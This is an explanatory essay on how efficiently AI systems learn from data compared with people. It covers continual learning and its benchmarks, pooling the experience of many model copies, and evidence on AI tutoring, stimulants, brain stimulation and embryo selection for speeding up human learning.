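EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, plays Atari video games by learning to predict what each move will lead to and how many points it will bring. Before choosing a move, it tries out a limited number of promising continuations in its learned model. As the model improves, it also uses it to work out better moves for situations recorded in its earlier play. In a standard test, it gets 100,000 moves in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play counts as 0 and a human reference score as 1, its average score was 2.43 and its median 1.29.

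The average hides large differences between games. The program beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. In Crazy Climber it scored 112,000 points to the human's 36,000, but in Private Eye it scored only 100 to about 70,000. It tends to fail in games where rewards are rare and a player has to explore systematically. Knowing beforehand what keys and doors are for should also help most in those games. Still, the program starts with no knowledge of any game. For people to need only a thousandth as much play as the program in the games it wins, they would have to reach the reference score after seven seconds.

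Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) applies the idea to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. Getting a diamond takes thousands of decisions with few rewards along the way. Dreamer 4 learned a simulation of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised entirely inside it. It became the first program to obtain diamonds without practising in the actual game, and it did much better than earlier programs that used 100 times as much data. When the researchers supplied the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, the simulation kept most of its ability to predict the effects of actions. Even so, a person who played for two hours a day would need more than three years to play for 2,500 hours.

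Both programs replace real experience with computation. Steven Byrnes, the brain researcher who expects an undiscovered kind of AI, objects to calling this humanlike efficiency. AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself, and even if a later version needed only 100 real games and imagined the rest, he would still think the 40 million mattered. A person who plays chess in their head isn't paying attention to anything else, so in people imagined practice takes the place of other experience. This is a fair point about the brain, but for an engineer with plenty of chips and few robots, the saving in data is just as useful however much imagining it takes.

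No one has shown that training in a learned simulation works for language models at the largest scales. Developers mostly use the real environment for reinforcement learning, for example by running a model's program to see whether it works, because that takes fewer resources than learning a simulation. Waymo and Tesla already train their commercial driving systems in learned simulations.

### How much of the gap is left

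A 12.9-fold saving, if it held at the scale of Llama 3, would cut that model's 75,000-fold gap to about 5,800-fold. That is fewer than four of the roughly sixteen doublings needed to close the gap. Multiplying the savings from the different methods would be a mistake, because repetition and synthetic documents both recover patterns that a single pass through the data misses, and nobody has shown that the gains are cumulative.

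The Slowrun also allows a more direct comparison with children, because its 100 million tokens are about as many words as a child has met by the age of nine. After 960 epochs, q0's models together correctly answered about half the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science tests on which guessing gets about a quarter right. This is a modest result after so many passes through the text, although a nine-year-old also has direct experience of the world that the questions are about.

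In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel doubts that training at the leading labs has become much more sample-efficient over the last few years. He credits most of the progress to more and better data.

Investors are betting that models can be trained on much less data. In October 2026, Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company founded about a year earlier, raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). It wants to train models with less data and less computing, and has no product yet. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the company estimates humans are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models, and that it is considering replacements for gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that nearly all current training relies on. The company is also doing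 more conventional work that would reduce the computing needed but not the data. The founders told Bloomberg that they were rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and that even 10% more performance per chip would be very valuable.

Other companies have related plans. Adaption Labs raised $50 million in February 2026 to develop efficient models that learn continuously, according to Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom* (2026). Flourish, which works on brain-inspired AI, was seeking about $500 million in May, mainly to make AI use less energy. Former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek's company, Core Automation, plans to start by automating its own research, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. This funding shows that experienced people think a better method is worth looking for, but it isn't evidence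 that one exists.

Despite the funding, dated forecasts of when machines will learn from much less data are scarce. The closest thing to one comes from Sara Hooker, a co-founder of Adaption Labs, who predicted in February 2026 that no leading lab would quadruple the size of its models within a year. Her forecast concerns the limits of the usual approach and gives no date for a better one. Tworek wants Core Automation's models to need 100 times less data, but The Decoder mentions no deadline. If the company succeeded at the scale of Llama 3, the gap would still be 750-fold.

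## Will models soon keep learning while they work?

People keep learning from a new job every day, but released language models mostly don't, because their parameters stay fixed while customers use them. They lack continual learning, which is the ability to retain what they learn from new experience after release without losing earlier skills.

### How new lessons erase old ones

A tiny model that predicts café bills might have two parameters, a price for coffee and a price for cake, both starting at zero. On the first day it trains only on bills of $6 for a coffee and a cake together. Training raises both parameters equally and stops at $3 each, because the total is then right. On the second day it trains only on single coffees, at $4. This raises the coffee parameter to $4 and leaves the cake parameter at $3. The model now gets single coffees right, but it predicts $7 for the pair instead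 of the $6 it had learned the day before.

The model had room for both facts, since prices of $4 for coffee and $2 for cake fit every bill. Alternating between the two kinds of bill during training would have led it to those prices. But the second day's training never checked the model against the first day's bills. In a large network, many skills share the same parameters, and the network can lose old skills so suddenly that researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. They have known about it since 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget even more.

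Developers have other reasons to keep a released model fixed. If every user's feedback changed the shared parameters, malicious users could teach the model racism, and well-meaning ones might gradually undo its training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, adds that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid. Giving each customer a separate copy would confine any damage to that copy, but it would be expensive, because chips run a set of parameters efficiently only when they handle many requests at once. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run efficiently. A single user with personal parameters might need more than 100 times as much computing for the same work.

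### Notes, adapters and two-speed memories

*Continual Learning Exam* describes all the remedies with one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and s for whatever the system stores outside them, such as notes and old conversations. The new experience is e, and U is the procedure that turns it into changes to θ or s. Today's products mostly change s and leave θ unchanged.

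The simplest way to do this is to keep the experience in the model's context, the text it is currently reading. Models can learn a task from that text without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. The largest context windows hold one or two million tokens. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, someone working eight hours a day takes in about two million words in six months. Those words would nearly fit, though what the person sees and does would not. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that longer contexts are an engineering problem. The chips have to store intermediate results for every token in the window, and a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones.

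When the context window fills up, the system can write a summary or store notes to look up later. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. No student would play well at the first attempt, however good the instructions became. Patel also found that his coding assistant would undo improvements they had made together, because the summary had left out the reasons for them.

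In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks much of this is fixable. He suggests writing the reason for an improvement into the code, where the model will see it again, or giving the model many edited examples to teach it a writer's style. That seems right for knowledge that people can put into words. It helps less with playing the saxophone, although Mowshowitz replies that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play one.

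A developer can also change θ, most directly by training on the new material mixed with old examples, as alternating the bills did in the café. This works, but the developer has to keep the old data and use more computing to train on it again. Another method penalises changes to parameters that earlier skills depend on. In the café, the pair's $6 total depends on both prices, so a strong penalty would protect that total by preventing the model from learning the price of a coffee.

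Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small correction to them. A table of 10,000 by 10,000 parameters has 100 million entries. The correction might be the product of two thin tables, 10,000 by 8 and 8 by 10,000, which have only 160,000 entries to learn. Google already lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

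A third approach imitates the division of labour in the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes slowly. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, pairs a frozen main model with a small memory network that adjusts its own parameters when the input is surprising. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends the idea to several layers that change at different speeds. Its test model, HOPE, beat standard models of its size on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't measure whether it could learn new skills in realistic work. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". Nested Learning's lead author also doubted that it would be enough.

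Distillation would move what a model has learned in context into its parameters. One copy of the model reads the full record of its work and does a range of tasks, while the developer saves the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. A second copy trains without the record until it gives similar probabilities. It then no longer needs the record, at least for what those tasks covered. Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that something like this will be necessary, because stored context can't keep growing forever and compressing experience helps a learner to generalise. But the training can make the second copy forget other things unless the developer mixes in old material.

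Some researchers think forgetting is close to solved. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He also has a stake in this being true, because he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

Even a model that didn't forget would have to know what to learn. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks models could do the same through reinforcement learning, but that they are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example. He sees both as differences of degree and thinks models are improving at both.

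### What the tests measure

A model may score well on a series of tasks just because it was good at them to begin with. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each system twice, once keeping its experience from earlier problems and once starting fresh on every problem. They used six kinds of work, including software engineering, forecasting disease outbreaks and strategic games. Each had hidden patterns that a system could discover only by doing the work.

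In one task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it doesn't use. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. The "gain" is the improvement due to experience, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

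Suppose a system uses 12 queries per question when it starts fresh and 9 when it can draw on its experience, and its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If the maximum reward is 1, the gain is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, or 25%.

That is about what the best system achieved across the six kinds of work. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its whole history in context, gained 25.4%. When the same model kept a notepad instead, it gained 18.2%. ACE, a more elaborate system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, gained 8.6% and was the most expensive, at about $63 per full run. Systems often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. These results partly support both Patel and Amodei. Notes lose something that the full record keeps, even in work that is mostly text and numbers, but a model with the full record does learn, without any change to its parameters.

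*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tests newer models on longer assignments. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job. A system has to pass each assignment to reach the next. It keeps its notes and files, but its parameters don't change. The best of 17 set-ups, Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks. Systems got feedback after a first failure and could resubmit once, which added 5.3 percentage points for the median set-up.

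The total is low partly because failing one level forfeits all later ones. A system with a constant 76% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 47% of all levels and finish 25% of the ladders, which is close to the actual result. So the score could reflect no improvement from level to level, or a good deal of improvement if the later levels are harder. We can't tell which, because the exam lacks a comparison run that starts fresh, like the one in *Continual Learning Bench*. The exam is better evidence of how reliably agents get through a series of related assignments than of how much they learn from them.

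Researchers are also starting to test this in AI research. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a sequence of machine-learning projects and measures how earlier projects affect the agents' starting point, experiments and final results on later ones.

### The forecasts so far

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He had spent more than 100 hours trying to get models to help with his Dwarkesh Podcast. They were tolerable at tasks such as picking clips from a transcript, but they didn't improve with feedback as his human editors had. That November, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the podcast that Patel was right to stress continual learning. Sutskever described a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows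 very little and goes out to learn a profession.

Amodei was more optimistic. In a July 2025 interview with Big Technology Podcast, he said there was "maybe some evidence" that the problem wasn't as difficult as it seemed. He pointed out that reasoning had also looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until reinforcement learning worked. In February 2026 he saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. His colleague Sholto Douglas had gone further, predicting it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, according to Transformer.

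By early December 2026, no leading developer had announced a general-purpose model whose parameters keep learning from its users' work. Patel still described continual learning as a future development in August, and *Continual Learning Exam* describes Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as relying on memory and skill routines designed in advance. With less than four weeks left, Douglas's forecast looks wrong by Patel's standard. A gain of about a quarter of what was possible is a weak basis for calling long contexts with good notes "satisfying", though the word is loose enough that someone might. Amodei's two years run until February 2028. In his reply to Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expects AI programmers to speed up the research first.

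Amodei also doubts that AI needs continual learning to have very large effects. He told Big Technology Podcast that ten million Nobel laureates who couldn't absorb anything new would still make many discoveries in biology. He later said that engineers at Anthropic rarely complain that Claude lacks a year's experience with their code. Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. If Patel is right, continual learning matters most in jobs where people never write down what they know.

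### What a thousand copies could learn

Patel also argued in a 2025 essay that continual learning could cause an intelligence explosion by itself. Copies of one model would take jobs throughout the economy and learn from them as people do, but the copies could then combine what they had learned, so a single model would end up knowing how to do every job. He wrote that such a model might amount to a superintelligence even if nobody improved the learning method further.

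To see how strong this effect could be, suppose that bookkeeping consists of 10,000 equally common lessons. Each copy comes across 20 lessons a day at random and needs to see a lesson only once. If L is the number of lessons and n the number of encounters, the expected number of different lessons is about

L × (1 − e^(−n/L)).

One copy working alone for 250 days has 5,000 encounters and learns about 3,900 lessons. The table shows what happens if many copies combine their lessons after a single day.

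| Copies | Encounters in one day | Different lessons learned | Lessons per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,813 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 8,647 | 8.6 |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 9,817 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

In one day, a thousand copies learn more than twice as much as one copy learns in a year. If copies learned this way in 500 occupations at once, the combined model would know most of each one by the next morning. No person could do that, but a model would need only to be copied and to have what its copies learned merged.

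But the copies increasingly repeat each other's experience. The second thousand copies add only 1,170 lessons, and once the pool has all 10,000, more copies add nothing until bookkeeping itself changes. In real jobs some lessons are much rarer than others, so learning would slow down gradually instead of stopping. In a December 2025 essay, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel himself doubted that the millionth consultant would see much that the others had missed, and suspected that the gains would follow a power law in the number of copies. If the number of lessons grew with the square root of the number of copies, for example, a million copies would learn about 32 times as many lessons as a thousand.

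The assumption that one encounter is enough to learn a lesson matters even more. If each lesson took 1,000 encounters, as it might with today's reinforcement learning, a thousand copies would need about 500 days to learn the trade. Pooling experience can therefore make up for poor sample efficiency where the experience is common. It helps little with situations that arise only twice a year in the whole economy, or with skills such as building a company, where results take years to appear.

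Merging is also harder than the table suggests. Two copies of the café model might start with coffee and cake priced at $3 each, and then one learns that coffee costs $4 and the other that cake costs $2. Averaging their parameters gives a merged model that prices coffee at $3.50 and cake at $2.50, so it has half-learned both lessons. If a thousand copies had each learned something different, averaging would shrink each change to a thousandth of its size. Adding the changes instead gives the right prices for the two café copies, but if a thousand copies had all learned the price of coffee, it would raise that price from $3 to $1,003.

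The developer could avoid this by collecting the experience itself and training one central model on all of it, together with older data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested a version of this to Patel, in which specialised agents bring their learning back to a "hive mind" that distils it in batches. This is slower and more expensive than merging parameters. The developer would also have to separate general lessons from local ones, since one firm may want its invoices sorted by date and another by customer, and keep out users who try to plant harmful behaviour. Patel accepts that pooling may be harder than updating one customer's model, but expects someone to solve the problem.

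Many companies won't want to share what their agents learn, especially if competitors use the same model. In the example, if 90% of firms refuse, the remaining hundred copies need ten days to learn what a thousand would have learned in one. If the firms that refuse are much like the others, refusal mostly causes delay. It does more harm when a whole kind of firm stays out, such as the few companies that make the most advanced chips, because the pool may never receive their lessons. In *8 Predictions*, Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who give them access to their sessions, and perhaps to withhold their best models from firms that refuse. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the start-up Engram instead imagine a separate model for everyone that is always training. Each customer's model would keep learning, but by default its lessons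 would not be pooled with those of other customers.

Even if all of this worked, the result would be closer to a very large one-off jump than to an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating. Under Patel's condition that the learning method doesn't improve, U in the formula stays fixed while θ and s get better. With a fixed number of copies, most of the learning comes early. A better model may win more customers and so gain experience faster, but that loop slows down once copies already do most of the available work. In his December essay, Patel also didn't expect the first company with continual learning to pull far ahead of the rest, because rivals had quickly neutralised earlier advantages of this kind. When Patel put the argument to him, Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible but wouldn't say how rapid, because the world is large and different parts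 of it move at different speeds.

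## Could people be made to learn much faster, and would science speed up?

People already keep learning on the job, and they need far fewer examples than machines do. The argument's first premise could still hold for people if augmentation made them learn much faster. Proposals range from teaching with chatbots to selecting embryos by their genes, and they differ widely in how well they work and how soon working scientists could benefit.

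### How much learners differ already

If some people naturally learned five times as fast as others, we would know that a human brain can do it. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, looked for such people in the records of tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. They had 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students, from late primary school to college. They divided each course into small skills, such as knowing to multiply before subtracting, and fitted a straight line to each student's progress on each skill:

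log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × earlier attempts

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A typical student started at about 65% correct, or 0.62 in log-odds, and gained about 0.1 with each attempt. Reaching 80%, or 1.39, therefore takes seven or eight attempts.

Students started at very different levels but seemed to improve at nearly the same rate. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) report that a student a quarter of the way up the ranking by starting level needed about 13 attempts to reach 80%, while one three quarters of the way up needed about 4. When students were ranked by learning rate instead, the figures were 8 and 7. Better preparation would therefore save about nine attempts, while turning a slow learner into a fast one would save about one.

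Later studies found the same pattern. *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, by Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, found it in over 15,000 users of a maths program that the researchers' employer sells. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) found that college chemistry students' learning rates hardly depended on how much maths they already knew.

But the result depends on which answers are included. When Lee and colleagues fitted the same model to only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates typically more than doubled, while the spread in starting levels barely changed. Many tutoring programs move students on once they have mastered a skill, so fast learners leave shorter records than slow learners. Skycak adds in *Critique of Paper* that measurement starts only after the lesson, so a student who understood the lesson at once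 is counted as having a high starting level, even though they may have learned faster than anyone else in the class.

The study is therefore better evidence that nearly everyone needs repeated practice than that everyone learns at the same speed. It also doesn't limit what better teaching could achieve, since all of these students used similar programs, with instant feedback and worked answers. Koedinger and colleagues think it almost certain that people learn faster under better conditions.

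### What an AI tutor adds

In summer 2026, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, on questions like those in the GRE, an American entrance exam for postgraduate study. Each participant took a 27-question test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test with new questions. The AI tutors' students improved by about 6 percentage points more than the people who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers. Human tutors did about equally well but typically charged $75 an hour, while the cheapest AI model that matched them cost 7 cents a session.

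The second test came right after the lesson, so we don't know how much the students remembered a month later. The study also had no group that practised alone for an hour, so some of the gain may have come from practice rather than tutoring.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested what students remembered. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half of the computer rooms were allowed to use AI. Everyone then took a test without help, and another about a week later.

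Students without AI went from about 31% correct before studying to 56% afterwards. Those with access to AI scored 7.2 points higher, so they learned about 28% more in the same time. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, about 20% of what the other group had gained and kept. If AI made no difference, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The initial 7.2-point lead may be slightly too high, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test.

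A fifth more learning per hour is a useful improvement, but it is far smaller than the thousandfold differences between people and machines. It is in line with the 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes collected, where the average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, close to their own 0.21 after a week. Students tend to expect more, and those who hadn't been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points.

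The same tools can also reduce learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) gave Turkish high-school students one of two chatbots for maths practice, one that gave answers on request and one that gave only hints. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) gave about half of a university class on mathematical proofs early access to AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), adults worked on fractions with a chatbot that already had the answers, then lost it without warning for the last three problems. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for up to 30 months as they took up AI tools of their own choice.

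| Study | Kind of help | Work done with AI | Work done later without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Gives answers | 48% more problems solved | Test score 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | Gives hints only | 127% more problems solved | No difference |
| *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* | Chat and homework feedback | Homework 2.6 points higher | No significant difference |
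| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Gives answers | More problems solved | 71% solved, against 77% |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Students' own choice | Homework scores 18% higher | Exam scores 20% lower |

(The figures for the two Turkish chatbots come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.)

In every row, students' work looked better while they had the tool, but they did not learn more. The most likely reason is that many let the AI do the exercise. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. In China, average homework time fell from 64 minutes to 45, and the losses in exam scores were concentrated among students who finished exceptionally fast. AI users who spent as long on homework as their classmates without AI had similar exam scores.

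These comparisons between users are weaker evidence than the trials themselves, because people chose how to use the tool. The Chinese result isn't from a randomised trial either. The estimated fall in monthly exam scores is 1.4 standard deviations. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls this extraordinarily large for education research and suggests that some other shock may have both pushed students towards AI and lowered their marks. Strömberg and colleagues reply that averaging over seven to nine subjects shrinks the standard deviation, and that the effect is about half as large when measured within one subject. Even the halved effect is about three times the gain that Contractor and Reyes found after a week.

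Well-designed AI tutoring can still help students learn. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which British pupils used a model trained specifically to teach. They solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors.

AI tutoring could speed up learning soonest because it is already available. A student who starts university at 18 in 2026 and trains until 30 will begin independent research in 2038, but established researchers can use the same tools today to learn a new field. There is less evidence on how well that works. Contractor and Reyes cite one experiment in which programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar software library did substantially worse on a later test taken without AI. In another, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work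 of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. If this pattern holds generally, people who already know enough to check what the AI tells them gain most.

### Drugs, currents and implants

Students and employees have long used prescription stimulants to try to think better. In *Not so smart*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, in sessions at least a week apart. In each session, participants had to choose the most valuable set of items that a knapsack could carry. The problem is hard because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of items.

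The drugs made people try harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. But they didn't find the best solution more often, and each item they moved improved the knapsack less, apparently because they searched more randomly. People who were better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

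That experiment tested problem solving, and the results for learning are a little better. According to *The impact of neuroscience on society* (2015), amphetamine and methylphenidate help healthy people learn, but mainly when the test comes some time after the lesson, so the drugs probably help the brain store memories. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* (2018) cites a review of trials that found methylphenidate had some effect on memory but none on attention or planning. Scientists need to remember things and solve problems, and these drugs may help with the first while harming the second. They have been on the market for decades, so if they could speed up science a great deal, they probably would have done so by now.

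Stimulating the brain with weak electric currents through the scalp also seems to involve a trade-off. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment in which stimulating one part of the brain helped people learn numerical material but made the new knowledge less automatic. Stimulating another part had the opposite effects. Companies already sell stimulation devices to the public, but a method that speeds up learning and slows down the use of what was learned may not save time overall.

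Stimulating nerves outside the brain has produced at least one encouraging result. Llanos and colleagues (2020) sent a faint current to a branch of the vagus nerve in the ear while English speakers learned to tell Mandarin tones apart. These learners became about 13% better at it than people who received no current. The benefit appeared only when the researchers paired the current with the easier tones, and the experiment involved just a few dozen people. Nobody knows whether the effect would carry over to other subjects, such as organic chemistry.

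Brain-computer interfaces have mostly restored abilities that people had lost. In 2023, Willett and colleagues turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The closest thing to faster learning is a 2018 experiment by Hampson and colleagues on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Stimulation modelled on each patient's brain activity improved their performance on memory tasks by roughly a third. Many of the patients had memory problems, so it is hard to say what the implant would do for a healthy scientist. Brain surgery also carries risks that a healthy person has little reason to accept for a gain of that size.

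Taking in information doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to learning faster, although many people hope for an implant that would feed it directly into the brain. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, the introductory article took about five minutes to read, and the students used nearly all of their 35 minutes. An implant that delivered the text instantly would have saved them about a seventh of the session. They spent the rest searching, writing and trying to understand.

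### Choosing and editing genes

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait such as IQ. The parents can then pick the embryo with the highest score.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could achieve. They assumed that inherited differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is

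1.54 × r × 7.5 points,

where r is the correlation between the score and the true inherited differences. A perfect score would gain about 11.5 points. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, put the gain at about 2.5 points with the scores available then, which corresponds to an r of about 0.2. Better scores move the result towards the upper figure, but ten embryos can't take it any further.

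No one can reliably convert IQ points into speed of learning, though the two are surely related. It is clearer when embryo selection could start to affect research. A child from an embryo chosen at the end of 2026 would be born in 2027, turn 18 in 2045 and, after twelve years of training, start independent research in 2057.

Editing genes could in principle go further than choosing among embryos, because it isn't limited to the variants the parents have. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and he later went to prison for it. He had aimed at a single gene, whereas a large change in intelligence would probably take hundreds of edits, each with a tiny effect. Geneticists also often can't tell which of several neighbouring variants causes the effect. And edited children would take as long to grow up as other children.

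### From faster learning to faster discovery

If one of these methods did work very well, it might matter for science. The economist Benjamin Jones gave the best-known reason in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008). Newborns know nothing, however much their society knows, so as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can respond by training for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by mastering a narrower field, which makes them depend on others for everything outside it. Either way, each person can contribute less on their own.

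Jones derived six predictions from this model and found that data on individual inventors agreed with all of them. The model also fits two trends that others had noticed, longer doctorates and larger teams. *Against the burden of knowledge* disputes the conclusion. Research may yield less for each dollar because institutions waste the money, or because good ideas now face more barriers to becoming products. Longer training and larger teams could have other causes, such as competition for academic jobs and the cost of equipment. Faster learning would help with the burden Jones describes, but not with these other problems.

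A researcher who trains from 18 to 30 and works until 65 has 35 years for research. If learning twice as fast halved the training time, research would start at 24 and last 41 years. The table repeats this calculation for other learning speeds, starting with the gain of about a fifth that Contractor and Reyes measured.

| Speed of learning | Years of training | Years of research | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
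| Today's | 12 | 35 | |
| 1.2 times | 10 | 37 | 6% |
| 2 times | 6 | 41 | 17% |
| 4 times | 3 | 44 | 26% |
| Instant | 0 | 47 | 34% |

Doubling learning speed would give a one-time increase of 17% in research time. If the shorter training started with people who turn 18 in 2027, they would begin research in 2033, alongside those who turned 18 in 2021 and trained for the full twelve years. Two year-groups would enter research each year through 2038, then one a year as before. The number of working researchers would rise by 17% over those six years and stay at that level. Even instant learning would increase research time by only a third, because researchers already spend most of their careers working after their training ends.

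The example overstates the gain from faster learning. A good part of those twelve years goes into doing research, especially during a doctorate, or waiting for experiments and jobs, and faster learning wouldn't shorten either.

It also leaves out several benefits that could be larger. Researchers never stop learning, so a faster learner saves time throughout a career. If today's researchers spend a quarter of each year catching up with their field, they have about 26 years left for original work. Doubling the speed of learning cuts that share to an eighth and leaves almost 36 of the 41 years. The gain is then 37% instead of 17%.

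People could also keep the twelve years of training and learn twice as much. A problem that needs four specialisms now takes four people, which makes six pairs of colleagues who have to understand each other. If everyone knew two of the specialisms, two people could do the work, and only one pair would have to understand each other. Some discoveries may depend on one person knowing both halves of an idea, and counting research years would not measure their value. Jones's argument implies that this kind of breadth has long been getting rarer.

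Faster learning could also increase the number of researchers. Some people give up because training takes too long or costs too much, and doubling the number who finish would have a far greater effect than giving each researcher six extra years. Koedinger and colleagues' finding is most hopeful here, because if students differ mainly in preparation, many more of them could reach the frontier with enough good practice. They would still need jobs and laboratories.

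However, faster discovery adds to what the next generation must learn. If the material grew by a year's worth of today's study every decade, people who learned twice as fast would need an extra six months of training per decade, and after 120 years their training would again take twelve years. If they also made discoveries faster, they would reach that point sooner.

### Can augmented people build better augmentation?

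Northcutt and colleagues think human augmentation might become self-reinforcing, a process they call recursive human self-improvement. They give three conditions for it: the technology must improve people's abilities, improved people must be better at using it, and that better use must bring consistent further gains. Their trial tested only the first condition, for one hour.

Even if all three conditions held, they would only describe people getting more and more out of a technology, and a loop also needs people to keep improving it. Most students who learn algebra from an AI tutor won't build the next one. AI tutors get better mainly because companies improve the models behind them, so this looks more like people benefiting from progress in AI than like a separate loop. Faster learning would help improve the tutors if AI tutoring made the researchers who develop AI, or those who study teaching,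 noticeably better at their work. That seems possible, but nobody has measured it.

Teaching tools could go through the feedback loop many times. If each new generation took three years to develop and spread, there could be ten before the first child from an embryo chosen today started a research career. But the gains from shorter training shrink quickly. The first doubling of learning speed saves six years, the next saves three, and the one after that saves a year and a half. For the loop to keep accelerating, the tools would have to give people broader knowledge or greater ability, and there is little evidence that any tool does this in healthy adults.

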